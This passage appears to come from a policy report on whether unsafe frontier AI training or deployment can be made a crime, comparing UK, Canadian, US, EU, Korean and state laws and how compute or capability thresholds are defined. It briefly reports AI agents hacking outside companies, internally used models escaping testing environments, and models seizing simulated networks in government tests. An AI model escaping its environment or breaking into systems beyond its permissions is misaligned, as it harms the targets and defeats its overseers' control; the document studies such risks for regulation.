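The rule is also limited by location. It covers foreign companies unless all the conduct happened abroad and the company would have committed no offence by doing the same thing itself. Most of the largest training runs take place outside the UK, so an offence of unsafe training would have to state that it applied abroad. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to show that some of the conduct happened in the UK, for instance that a manager in London approved the run.

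### Other powers and bills

Ministers can already create some offences about AI in physical products. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets them make product safety regulations and attach criminal penalties. The Act covers tangible goods, so it could probably support a rule about the software in a talking toy, but not one about a model people use through a website.

Lord Holmes of Richmond proposed a more general law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in 2023 and again in 2025, but it never became law. It would have set up a single AI authority, and a short clause would have allowed regulations made under the bill to create offences. Ministers could then have defined entire crimes with much less guidance from Parliament than section 216A provides, which its critics already considered inadequate.

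The government has not introduced a general AI bill of its own, and the 2026 King's Speech, which announces the laws a government plans for the coming session, did not include one. The government has instead proposed the Regulating for Growth Bill, which includes a power to relax rules. This could make it easier to try out new technology, but it would not create an offence of dangerous AI training, and no such offence exists now.

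The most significant recent proposal is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from hackers. AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during 2026, and in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power or obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On 19 October the government tabled a new clause, whose details it would set out in secondary legislation after consulting the industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

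In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could be covered if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith opposed the way ministers had introduced the clause and pointed out that it had again arrived at the last main stage for amendments. She also worried about access, citing research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States.

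A duty to let the government test a model would help any future regulator of frontier AI, because a regulator cannot enforce a safety standard on a model it cannot examine. But the duty would not determine which test results are bad enough to make training or releasing a model a crime.

None of these powers yet defines unsafe frontier training. Section 216A comes closest to covering deployment because it lets ministers regulate the "design, operation or use" of AI services, but only in connection with illegal content and priority offences. A developer that trained a model that could help design a pathogen, and kept it on its own servers, would probably not be providing an AI service.

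A month after the government tabled the cyber clause, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed what was missing. The first item was a definition of the harms and the acceptable risks. Others included statutory access to models, controls on training and on companies' internal use of their own models, and a power to stop dangerous work.

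## Which other AI laws leave key definitions to ministers or regulators?

Canada, the United States, the European Union, South Korea and two American states have each tried to define which AI systems their laws cover, the kind of definition that MPs found missing in Britain. They differ in who can change the definition later, and in whether a change affects who can go to prison or only who can be fined.

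### Canada's offences without a definition

In June 2022 the Canadian government proposed offences that depended on a definition it had not yet written. They were in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Part 3 of a larger privacy bill, Bill C-27. Most of AIDA's duties applied to people responsible for a "high-impact system". The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) defined this as any AI system that met criteria "established in regulations". The federal cabinet would make the regulations, which in Canada normally need no vote in Parliament.

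People responsible for these systems would have had to reduce the risks, monitor whether their precautions worked, publish a plain description of the system and tell the minister about serious harm. The bill also left much of the detail of these duties to regulations, so the cabinet would have decided both who had to comply and much of what compliance involved.

The first group of offences covered breaches of the duties, for which a company could be fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. An individual could be fined but not imprisoned, and a defendant who had exercised due diligence would be acquitted. The second group carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of revenue, and up to five years in prison for individuals, according to Mondaq's *Canada's Proposed Private Sector Artificial Intelligence Legislation Under Bill C-27*.

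The second group included making an AI system available when the person knew it was likely to cause serious harm, or was reckless about that, and the harm then happened. This offence applied to any AI system, whether or not it was high-impact. The cabinet could therefore have used the definition of "high-impact" to change who faced a fine for poor record-keeping, but not to widen the offence that carried a prison sentence. Parliament itself would have set that offence's fault element, harm and maximum sentence.

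That offence was weak because it required serious harm. A developer that recklessly released a model capable of helping to design a pathogen would have committed no crime under it until the model's use caused such harm. The duty to reduce risks applied earlier, but nobody could say in 2022 whether it would cover such a model.

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Canada's proposed AI law*, described the bill as an authorising framework that left most of the detail to future regulations. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* defended the bill as the first step towards a new regulatory system. Regulation often develops this way, but that defence did not help an MP who wanted to know which companies the offences would apply to. British peers had the same complaint about clause 34 of the Children and Social Work Bill.

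Unless the government chose someone else, the responsible minister would be the Minister of Industry, whose department also promotes the technology sector. Britain likewise had one department both promote and regulate offshore oil until the Piper Alpha disaster.

On 28 November 2023, François-Philippe Champagne (2023), then Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, sent a committee of MPs the full text of his proposed amendments to Bill C-27. Under the main change, shown in the redline in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class listed in a schedule to the Act. The classes included decisions about hiring, health care and policing.

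MPs could now see and debate the list, although the cabinet could still have amended the schedule by regulation. The amendments also added separate obligations for general-purpose systems, which the bill would have defined as systems suited to many fields and purposes, including some that nobody had contemplated during development. That definition would probably have covered every frontier model without a compute threshold. It would also have covered many weaker models, because it depended on how widely a system could be used rather than how dangerous it was.

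Parliament never passed either version. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, as KYE Protocol's *AIDA — Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* notes. It had been introduced two and a half years earlier, and Canada still had neither the offences nor the regulations.

### The American rule on model weights

In the same month, an American agency set a technical definition on which a prison sentence could depend, which the Canadian bill had avoided. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, decides which goods and technologies need an export licence. On 15 January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which among other things controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

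Congress had not voted on that number, or on whether to control model weights at all. The Export Control Reform Act 2018 lets the executive decide which items to control for reasons of national security or foreign policy, and makes a wilful breach of the controls a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. It also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to consult the public before making a rule. BIS published this rule as an "interim final rule", which became law before the agency took comments.

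The exceptions narrowed the rule considerably. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights to most places without a licence. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, the rule did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

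Under that last exception, the scope of the offence could change without any official acting. If a company needed a licence to send its model's weights to a data centre abroad, and a rival in another country published a stronger open-weight model, the company could have lawfully sent its weights without a licence the next day. The British shipping rules also change automatically, but only after governments agree to amend a treaty. Changes under the exception could only narrow the offence, so they would not have unexpectedly made anyone's conduct criminal.

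The rule lasted about four months. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security criticised the rule's burden on companies and its effect on relations with other countries. The bureau planned to issue a regulation formalising the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

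Lawyers then disagreed about what remained of the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* described the control on model weights as "effectively" removed. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* was more cautious, noting that the agency had not specifically addressed the weights. Pillsbury, another law firm, said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress.

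The control on weights no longer seems to apply in practice, but the press release announcing its removal did not repeal the regulation. The usual time limit for prosecuting a federal crime is five years, which is longer than a presidential term, so a company could be charged under a later president. It would have a good defence, since the government had publicly said the rule would be removed. But it would have to make that defence in a criminal court, so a cautious company may prefer to apply for a licence it probably doesn't need.

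The episode shows both an advantage and a drawback of delegation. The agency produced a detailed rule on a new technology far faster than Congress was likely to, but the next administration could abandon it just as fast. A developer planning a data centre abroad had to work out its position under three legal situations in five months.

### The EU's threshold

The EU AI Act sets a training compute threshold in the legislation but lets the European Commission change it. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model has extra duties, including testing it and reducing "systemic" risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

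The Commission changes the threshold by a delegated act, the EU's closest equivalent to a statutory instrument. The European Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three, but neither can amend the change. Giving the Commission this power treats the threshold as a non-essential element of the law, which seems reasonable while the consequences are administrative. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, but nobody can go to prison under the Act.

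Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to keep the threshold in line with the technology. This sounds firmer than the British power over AI services, but the Commission has not acted quickly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that officials would brief member states on an update in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update in April 2026. The threshold dated from 2023, and tens of models were likely to cross it in the following months.

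The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment's stated purpose was to simplify how the Act is put into practice, and the Commission had preferred to keep the question of the threshold separate from such reforms.

Supporters of a higher threshold had different reasons for wanting it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, supported an update because the technology had moved on. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. A delegated act raising the threshold would look the same whichever argument had persuaded the Commission. This is a good reason to require whoever changes a threshold to publish the evidence for the new one.

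Delay in updating the threshold matters less here than it would for a crime, because a developer whose unremarkable model crosses an outdated threshold has to do some extra testing and paperwork. If crossing it without permission were an offence, more ordinary companies would risk prosecution each year the threshold stayed out of date.

### California and New York

California's legislature considered two ways to keep a threshold up to date. The first was in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than US$100 million to train. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year by regulation, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

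The US$100 million minimum would have stayed in the Act, so the board could have approved a much lower compute threshold without bringing in a university laboratory or a small start-up, neither of which spends that much on one model. This is a good way to limit a delegated power, because the legislature keeps control of the spending minimum while experts adjust the compute threshold as technology advances.

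Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected more to the threshold than to the board. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The penalties in the bill's final version were civil.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires less of developers and delegates less to officials. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above US$500 million. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. A developer that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of up to US$1 million per violation, which the state attorney general must seek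 in court.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 but complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By then she had agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, and the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

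New York, unlike California, gives officials a general power to make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the power goes to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Polk adds that the office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. An American agency cannot make a rule that contradicts a figure in the statute, so the office could probably add detail to the duties but not change the main threshold. The penalties are civil, up to US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones.

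The remedy Hochul accepted does not fully match her complaint that the law was too vague. New York wrote more into the law, but it also gave an office the power to fill gaps. For a developer, an office that can answer questions and issue rules may well be more useful than a longer Act. But its rules could also add obligations without another vote in the legislature.

### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies safety duties to AI systems whose training exceeds a certain amount of computation, and leaves that amount to presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Act and its decree took effect together on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Developers of these systems must assess and manage risks throughout a system's life and report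 the results to the science ministry.

South Korea's National Assembly chose the subject of the rule, and the cabinet set the compute threshold through a presidential decree, which the Assembly does not vote on. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice in which ministry officials combine that threshold with further, risk-based criteria for deciding which systems have to comply in borderline cases.

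Layers like these make it easier for a ministry to correct its own mistakes. They also make it harder for a developer to predict whether it must comply, because it can count its own operations but may not know how an official will assess its risks. However, the extra criteria make it less likely that a large but harmless system has to comply merely because of its size.

Officials called South Korea's law the first in the world to set safety obligations for frontier AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer could easily pay the maximum fine, so the arrangement is weak evidence of whether Korean politicians would trust a decree to define a serious crime. The small fine may explain why they were willing to leave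 the number out of the Act.

### Bills before the US Congress

American politicians have been much more willing to propose prison sentences. By autumn 2026, several AI industry leaders were asking for federal rules, and members of Congress had proposed at least two bills that would criminalize some frontier AI development or deployment.

The harsher bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that artificial superintelligence means a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The bill would also pause "advanced" systems, those trained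 with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department's rules would require developers to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers who recklessly broke it could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison penalty to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

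Congress would therefore define the worst offence itself, but the definition is imprecise because "most domains or tasks" depends on how one counts tasks. Under the sponsors' earlier summary, a system had to match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains", which a prosecutor could prove more easily. The summary also covered a system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level. Whether a developer was liable to 20 years in prison could depend on which wording the drafters kept.

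The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar's examples were the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that AI already in use has the banned traits by the sponsors' own account. The objection is hard to answer for deception, since ordinary chatbots can mislead people. The sponsors might reply that the ban is meant to stop some current systems. If so, the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" gives developers poor notice of what the bill prohibits, and the department would have to explain much of it in its rules.

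The recklessness requirement would protect an executive who had tested a model carefully and honestly believed that it fell short of the definition. An executive who started a training run during the pause would have little to dispute, because it is easy to check whether a run reached 10^25 operations. But the EU's experience suggests that this part of the bill would affect tens of models, most of which nobody would call superintelligent.

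The other criminal bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, delegates almost nothing. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it in October, after AI agents had broken into companies' computers. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. No agency would define "reasonable". Hawley openly opposed letting AI companies help write regulations, and this approach keeps them out.

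It instead leaves the definition to judges and juries after the event, so a developer could not look up which safeguards were enough. The phrase "had reason to know" makes this harsher because it would allow a conviction for carelessness.

Hawley had earlier supported a quite different method in S. 2938, which he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal in 2025. The bill would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition of the models covered by rule, but it would apply only if Congress approved, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The text published by the U.S. Congress sets a fine of at least US$1 million for each day of a breach. The clause does not mention prison and leaves some doubt about whether the fine would be criminal or civil.

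This is similar to Britain's affirmative procedure, in that experts propose the change and elected politicians approve it. It is probably slower in the United States, because a British government normally controls the Commons, while an American president's party may control neither chamber of Congress. A divided Congress could easily leave a threshold unchanged for years.

Other drafts would let the government stop a dangerous model without making its release a crime in itself. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, that draft would let the government block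 a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of damage above US$1 billion.

Those figures describe the harm, and the court decides whether it is likely enough, based on the evidence about one model. A developer has an interest in a high threshold and in requiring a judge's approval. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft was weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, but still called it "pretty reasonable".

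None of these proposals is law. The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A federal law that overrode state laws could remove parts of the Californian and New York regimes before officials had used them much.

### Who can move the line, and what depends on it

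| Law or bill | Who may change the key definition | What a breach can lead to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AIDA as introduced | Cabinet, by regulation | Criminal fines for breaking duties on high-impact systems. Prison only for offences that did not use the definition | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| US rule on model weights | The Bureau of Industry and Security, by rule | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilful breach | Rescission announced in May 2025 |
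| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Civil fine | In force |
| California, SB 1047 | A state agency, with a board's approval (compute figure only) | Civil penalty | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | The legislature, after officials' recommendations | Civil penalty | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably only the legislature for the threshold. An office can make rules on the duties | Civil penalty | Takes effect in January 2027 |
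| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Cabinet, by presidential decree, with further criteria in a ministry notice | Small administrative fine | In force |
| US, S. 2938 | The Energy Secretary, if Congress approves | Fine of at least US$1 million a day | Bill |
| US, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress for superintelligence. A new department would write the development rules | Up to 20 years in prison | Bill |
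| US, AI Agent Accountability Act | Nobody. Courts would decide what safeguards are reasonable | Criminal and civil liability | Bill |

Under the laws now in force, a frontier developer that breaks its safety duties faces a civil or administrative penalty, regardless of who sets the threshold. The Canadian government was willing to let the cabinet define who could commit some offences, but not those that carried prison. Only the American rule on model weights attached a prison term to a numerical threshold chosen by an agency. The agency acted under an old type of power that Congress had granted for national security, not under a law about AI.

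The severity of the penalty does not seem to explain who controls each definition. California's legislature kept control of the threshold although the penalties were only financial, while Congress had given the export agency far more freedom even though violations can bring 20 years in prison. Each legislature seems mostly to have followed the habits of its field. Export officials have long written lists of controlled goods, and they used the same approach here.

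Letting officials set the numbers has not kept those numbers up to date either. The Commission can raise its threshold without a new law, but it was still undecided about doing so nearly three years after the figure was chosen.

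## Can unsafe frontier training or deployment be defined precisely enough to punish?

An offence of unsafe frontier AI would need to define which models it covers, what conduct it prohibits, and what makes that conduct unsafe. Definitions precise enough for a civil fine may be too vague for a prison sentence. A developer's lawyers must be able to apply them before the company acts. A prosecutor must later prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, against a company that knows far more about the model than anyone else in the courtroom.

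### Counting operations

Lawmakers use different names for roughly the same group of models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an American executive order referred to "dual-use foundation models" and the EU AI Act to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", while many researchers and developers prefer "frontier models". A company cannot tell from any of these phrases whether its next model counts, so many laws add a compute threshold.

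Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. A developer can estimate the computation before a run starts, outsiders can check the estimate, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look, not which precautions those models need. On that view, a developer might commit an offence by crossing the threshold without telling the regulator, but crossing it would not make the training unsafe.

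Computation has also become a less reliable guide to capability. Developers first "pretrain" a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training rewards successful attempts. Caputo (2025) warned that companies were moving away from ever larger pretraining runs, with serious consequences for regulations that assumed this growth would continue. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of GPT-5, which would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue OpenAI's earlier trend. The research group Epoch AI estimated that it used less than the model before it.

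Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. An offence limited to models above 10^26 would therefore miss most of a leading developer's recent models. A threshold of 10^25 would catch more of them, but also many models that nobody considers dangerous, and there may be no threshold that separates dangerous models from the rest.

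### The day a training run becomes a crime

Even a simple number leaves room for argument. Suppose an Act makes it an offence to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence. Engineers usually estimate the operations in pretraining like this:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training works out how to adjust it. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and then only those count.)

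A developer plans to train a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. Pretraining will take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below 10^26, so the developer doesn't apply for a licence. It then uses another 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.12 × 10^26. If its computers perform 8 × 10^23 operations a day, pretraining lasts 90 days and reinforcement learning lasts 50. The total reaches 10^26 at the end of day 125.

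If the offence is exceeding the threshold, the crime begins only when the run crosses it, although the model on day 126 is almost the same as the model on day 124. The regulator would be stopping a model that is nearly finished. Parliament could instead make it an offence to start a run that the developer intends to take past the threshold. The crime would then begin on day 1, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the company had already planned the extra training. A company that decided only on day 100 to go past the threshold would have committed no offence by starting.

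Requiring developers to notify the regulator at a lower compute threshold would help. If the threshold were 5 × 10^25 operations, the developer would have to report on day 63, while the regulator still had time to ask what the developer planned to do next.

The Act would also have to define which operations count. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation is spent generating the model's attempts at each task, before the training adjusts any parameters. Suppose 3 × 10^25 of the extra operations are of this kind. If the law excludes them, the total is 8.2 × 10^25 and there is no crime. California's SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning and other later modifications. An Act that mentioned only "training" would leave unclear whether generating attempts is training or use.

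If the developer publishes its model after pretraining and another company adds the later 4 × 10^25 operations, that company crosses the threshold after doing about a third of the work. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, drafted a model bill on product liability that instead uses the test of whether somebody other than the developer has made a "substantial alteration", which includes a modification that materially changes the model's capabilities. This test is better because a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards, but nobody can apply it by arithmetic.

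### Capability and company size

A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. But a developer may not know its model's capabilities until after training, sometimes long after. Such a threshold is therefore poorly suited to an offence of starting a dangerous training run.

Fixed test scores also become outdated quickly. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the test was published in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and no model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. An Act that set a threshold of 85% in 2023 would have covered only frontier models at first, but by 2025 it would also have covered unremarkable ones.

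The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in relation to the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports a definition that changes as models improve, so that it always covers a small group. A relative definition makes sense for deciding where a regulator should focus, but it would be strange in a criminal offence because, as with the American rule on model weights, a model could leave the category when a rival released a better one, without becoming any less dangerous. A company starting a six-month training run would also have to guess how good its rivals' models would be by the end.

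In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. They point out that American law already takes this approach in fields such as insurance, where risky products change quickly. A company knows on the first day of a training run whether it counts as large, and its accountants can prove it. Regulating by size also covers risks that don't belong to any one model, such as poor security across a whole laboratory. One drawback is that a small company can train a dangerous model, perhaps by copying a larger company's methods. Another is that most of what a large company makes is harmless.

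Different legal duties can have different thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agreed with that report that different policies merit different criteria for inclusion. A duty to register could cover any company that spends more than a modest amount, since registering costs little. An offence punishable with prison could cover only companies that an official had told in writing that a particular model was subject to the law. Such a letter gives better notice than any formula, provided the company can challenge it.

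### Training, internal use and release

Release is the easiest act to prove, because customers can say when they first used the model. It also seemed the most dangerous moment until recent incidents in which, according to the Cato Institute, models that developers were using internally escaped their testing environments. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training and asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review incidents of this kind. An offence of unsafe release would not cover any of this conduct.

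Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to require a risk assessment before each training run, before a company uses the model internally, and before release (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). A criminal statute would need to define each of these points separately.

Training is hard for outsiders to see. When Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* observed that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. A prosecutor could demand the company's records and use data centre logs to establish when thousands of chips began working together. It would be harder to establish which of many experiments began the training run, especially if the new model was developed from an old one.

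Internal use is the vaguest of the three. During reinforcement learning a model may already be writing and running programs, so it is acting while still in training. The purpose of the use can be unclear too. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it won't use the model to make future models more capable, but it exempts safety work. If an engineer asks the model during those 14 days to speed up software that both the safety team and the capabilities team use, it is unclear whether the exemption applies. A company can reasonably decide such cases itself when the rule is voluntary, but not when breaking the rule is a crime.

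In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that could be used to limit how much computation a company uses to make AI more capable, and that would hold even if companies relabelled their work. They preferred wrongly counting harmless work as capabilities research to missing actual capabilities research. This is sensible when a mistake deprives a company of some computing time, but criminal law follows the opposite principle, that it is better to acquit a guilty defendant than to convict an innocent one.

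An offence of unsafe internal use would therefore work better if it did not depend on the purpose of the work. It could prohibit a company from giving staff or automated systems access to a new model outside a sealed test environment before the company completes a required assessment. A court could check compliance by comparing the dates in the access logs with the date of the assessment.

### What could make the conduct unsafe

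Harm is the most obvious evidence that a model was unsafe, and a jury could assess it without forecasting anything. But a test based on harm would, like Canada's proposed offence, apply only after serious harm had occurred. It would also treat two developers who took the same risk differently if only one of their models hurt somebody. Causation would be a problem too, because in English law a person's free and deliberate act normally means that anyone who acted earlier did not cause the result. If a terrorist chose to use a model to make a weapon, the developer would probably not have caused the deaths unless the Act adopted a wider test.

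Parliament could instead make it an offence to go ahead with training or deployment after finding a dangerous capability. Many developers have published frameworks that name such capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for this capability, in which evaluators ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

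The result may not be decisive. Suppose 10 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 40 succeed without it. If the model made no difference and everyone had a one in five chance of success, a gap at least this large in the model's favour would still appear about one time in six. A cautious regulator might well order more safeguards on that evidence, but a criminal court should not treat it as proof that the model helps people make weapons. An offence that a company can commit only if its tests find a danger also gives the company a reason not to test, so the law would need to impose a duty to test as well.

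A missing safeguard is easier to prove. The law could require a developer to train on computers isolated from the internet, encrypt the model's weights, or have an outside evaluator finish certain tests before release. The genetic engineering rules work like this, and a laboratory can break them even if nothing escapes. But the list of safeguards could become outdated. A company could then follow every item and still act recklessly, or be prosecuted for omitting a step that no longer matters.

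The remaining option is to hold a developer to its own safety plan. A company can hardly complain that it had poor notice of rules it wrote itself, and it can tailor the plan to its models. But the plans are voluntary and easy to change. ARI, an American advocacy group, says each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments in the past two years. Making every breach a crime would encourage companies to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

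Whether developers are complying with their existing safety policies is already open to dispute. In November 2026 METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed already to have crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would publish its own assessment against the policy. He also accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating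 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

If crossing that threshold without extra precautions were a crime, a prosecution could depend on whether the true figure was 1.3 or 3, and on what "dramatic" meant. A commitment such as "we will complete these four tests before release" would be much easier to enforce.

### Tests that go out of date

Parliament or a regulator would struggle to fix these problems with better tests, because the tests have trouble keeping up with the models. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended computer network that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had built for testing. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model had never done. A pass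 mark based on the April test would have stopped distinguishing between leading models within eight months.

A defence lawyer would also ask about the test conditions. The institute ran the December tests with the models' safeguards off and no one defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. This casts little doubt on the general finding that the models are very good at hacking. But if an offence required a model to break in from a specified starting point, the setup error might be enough for an acquittal.

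Even careful measurements can be too imprecise for a precise legal threshold. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Understanding AI reported that the plausible range for one model was 5 to 66 hours. If the law banned the release of models above 40 hours, a court couldn't tell whether that model exceeded the limit. The title of a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the difficulty is growing.

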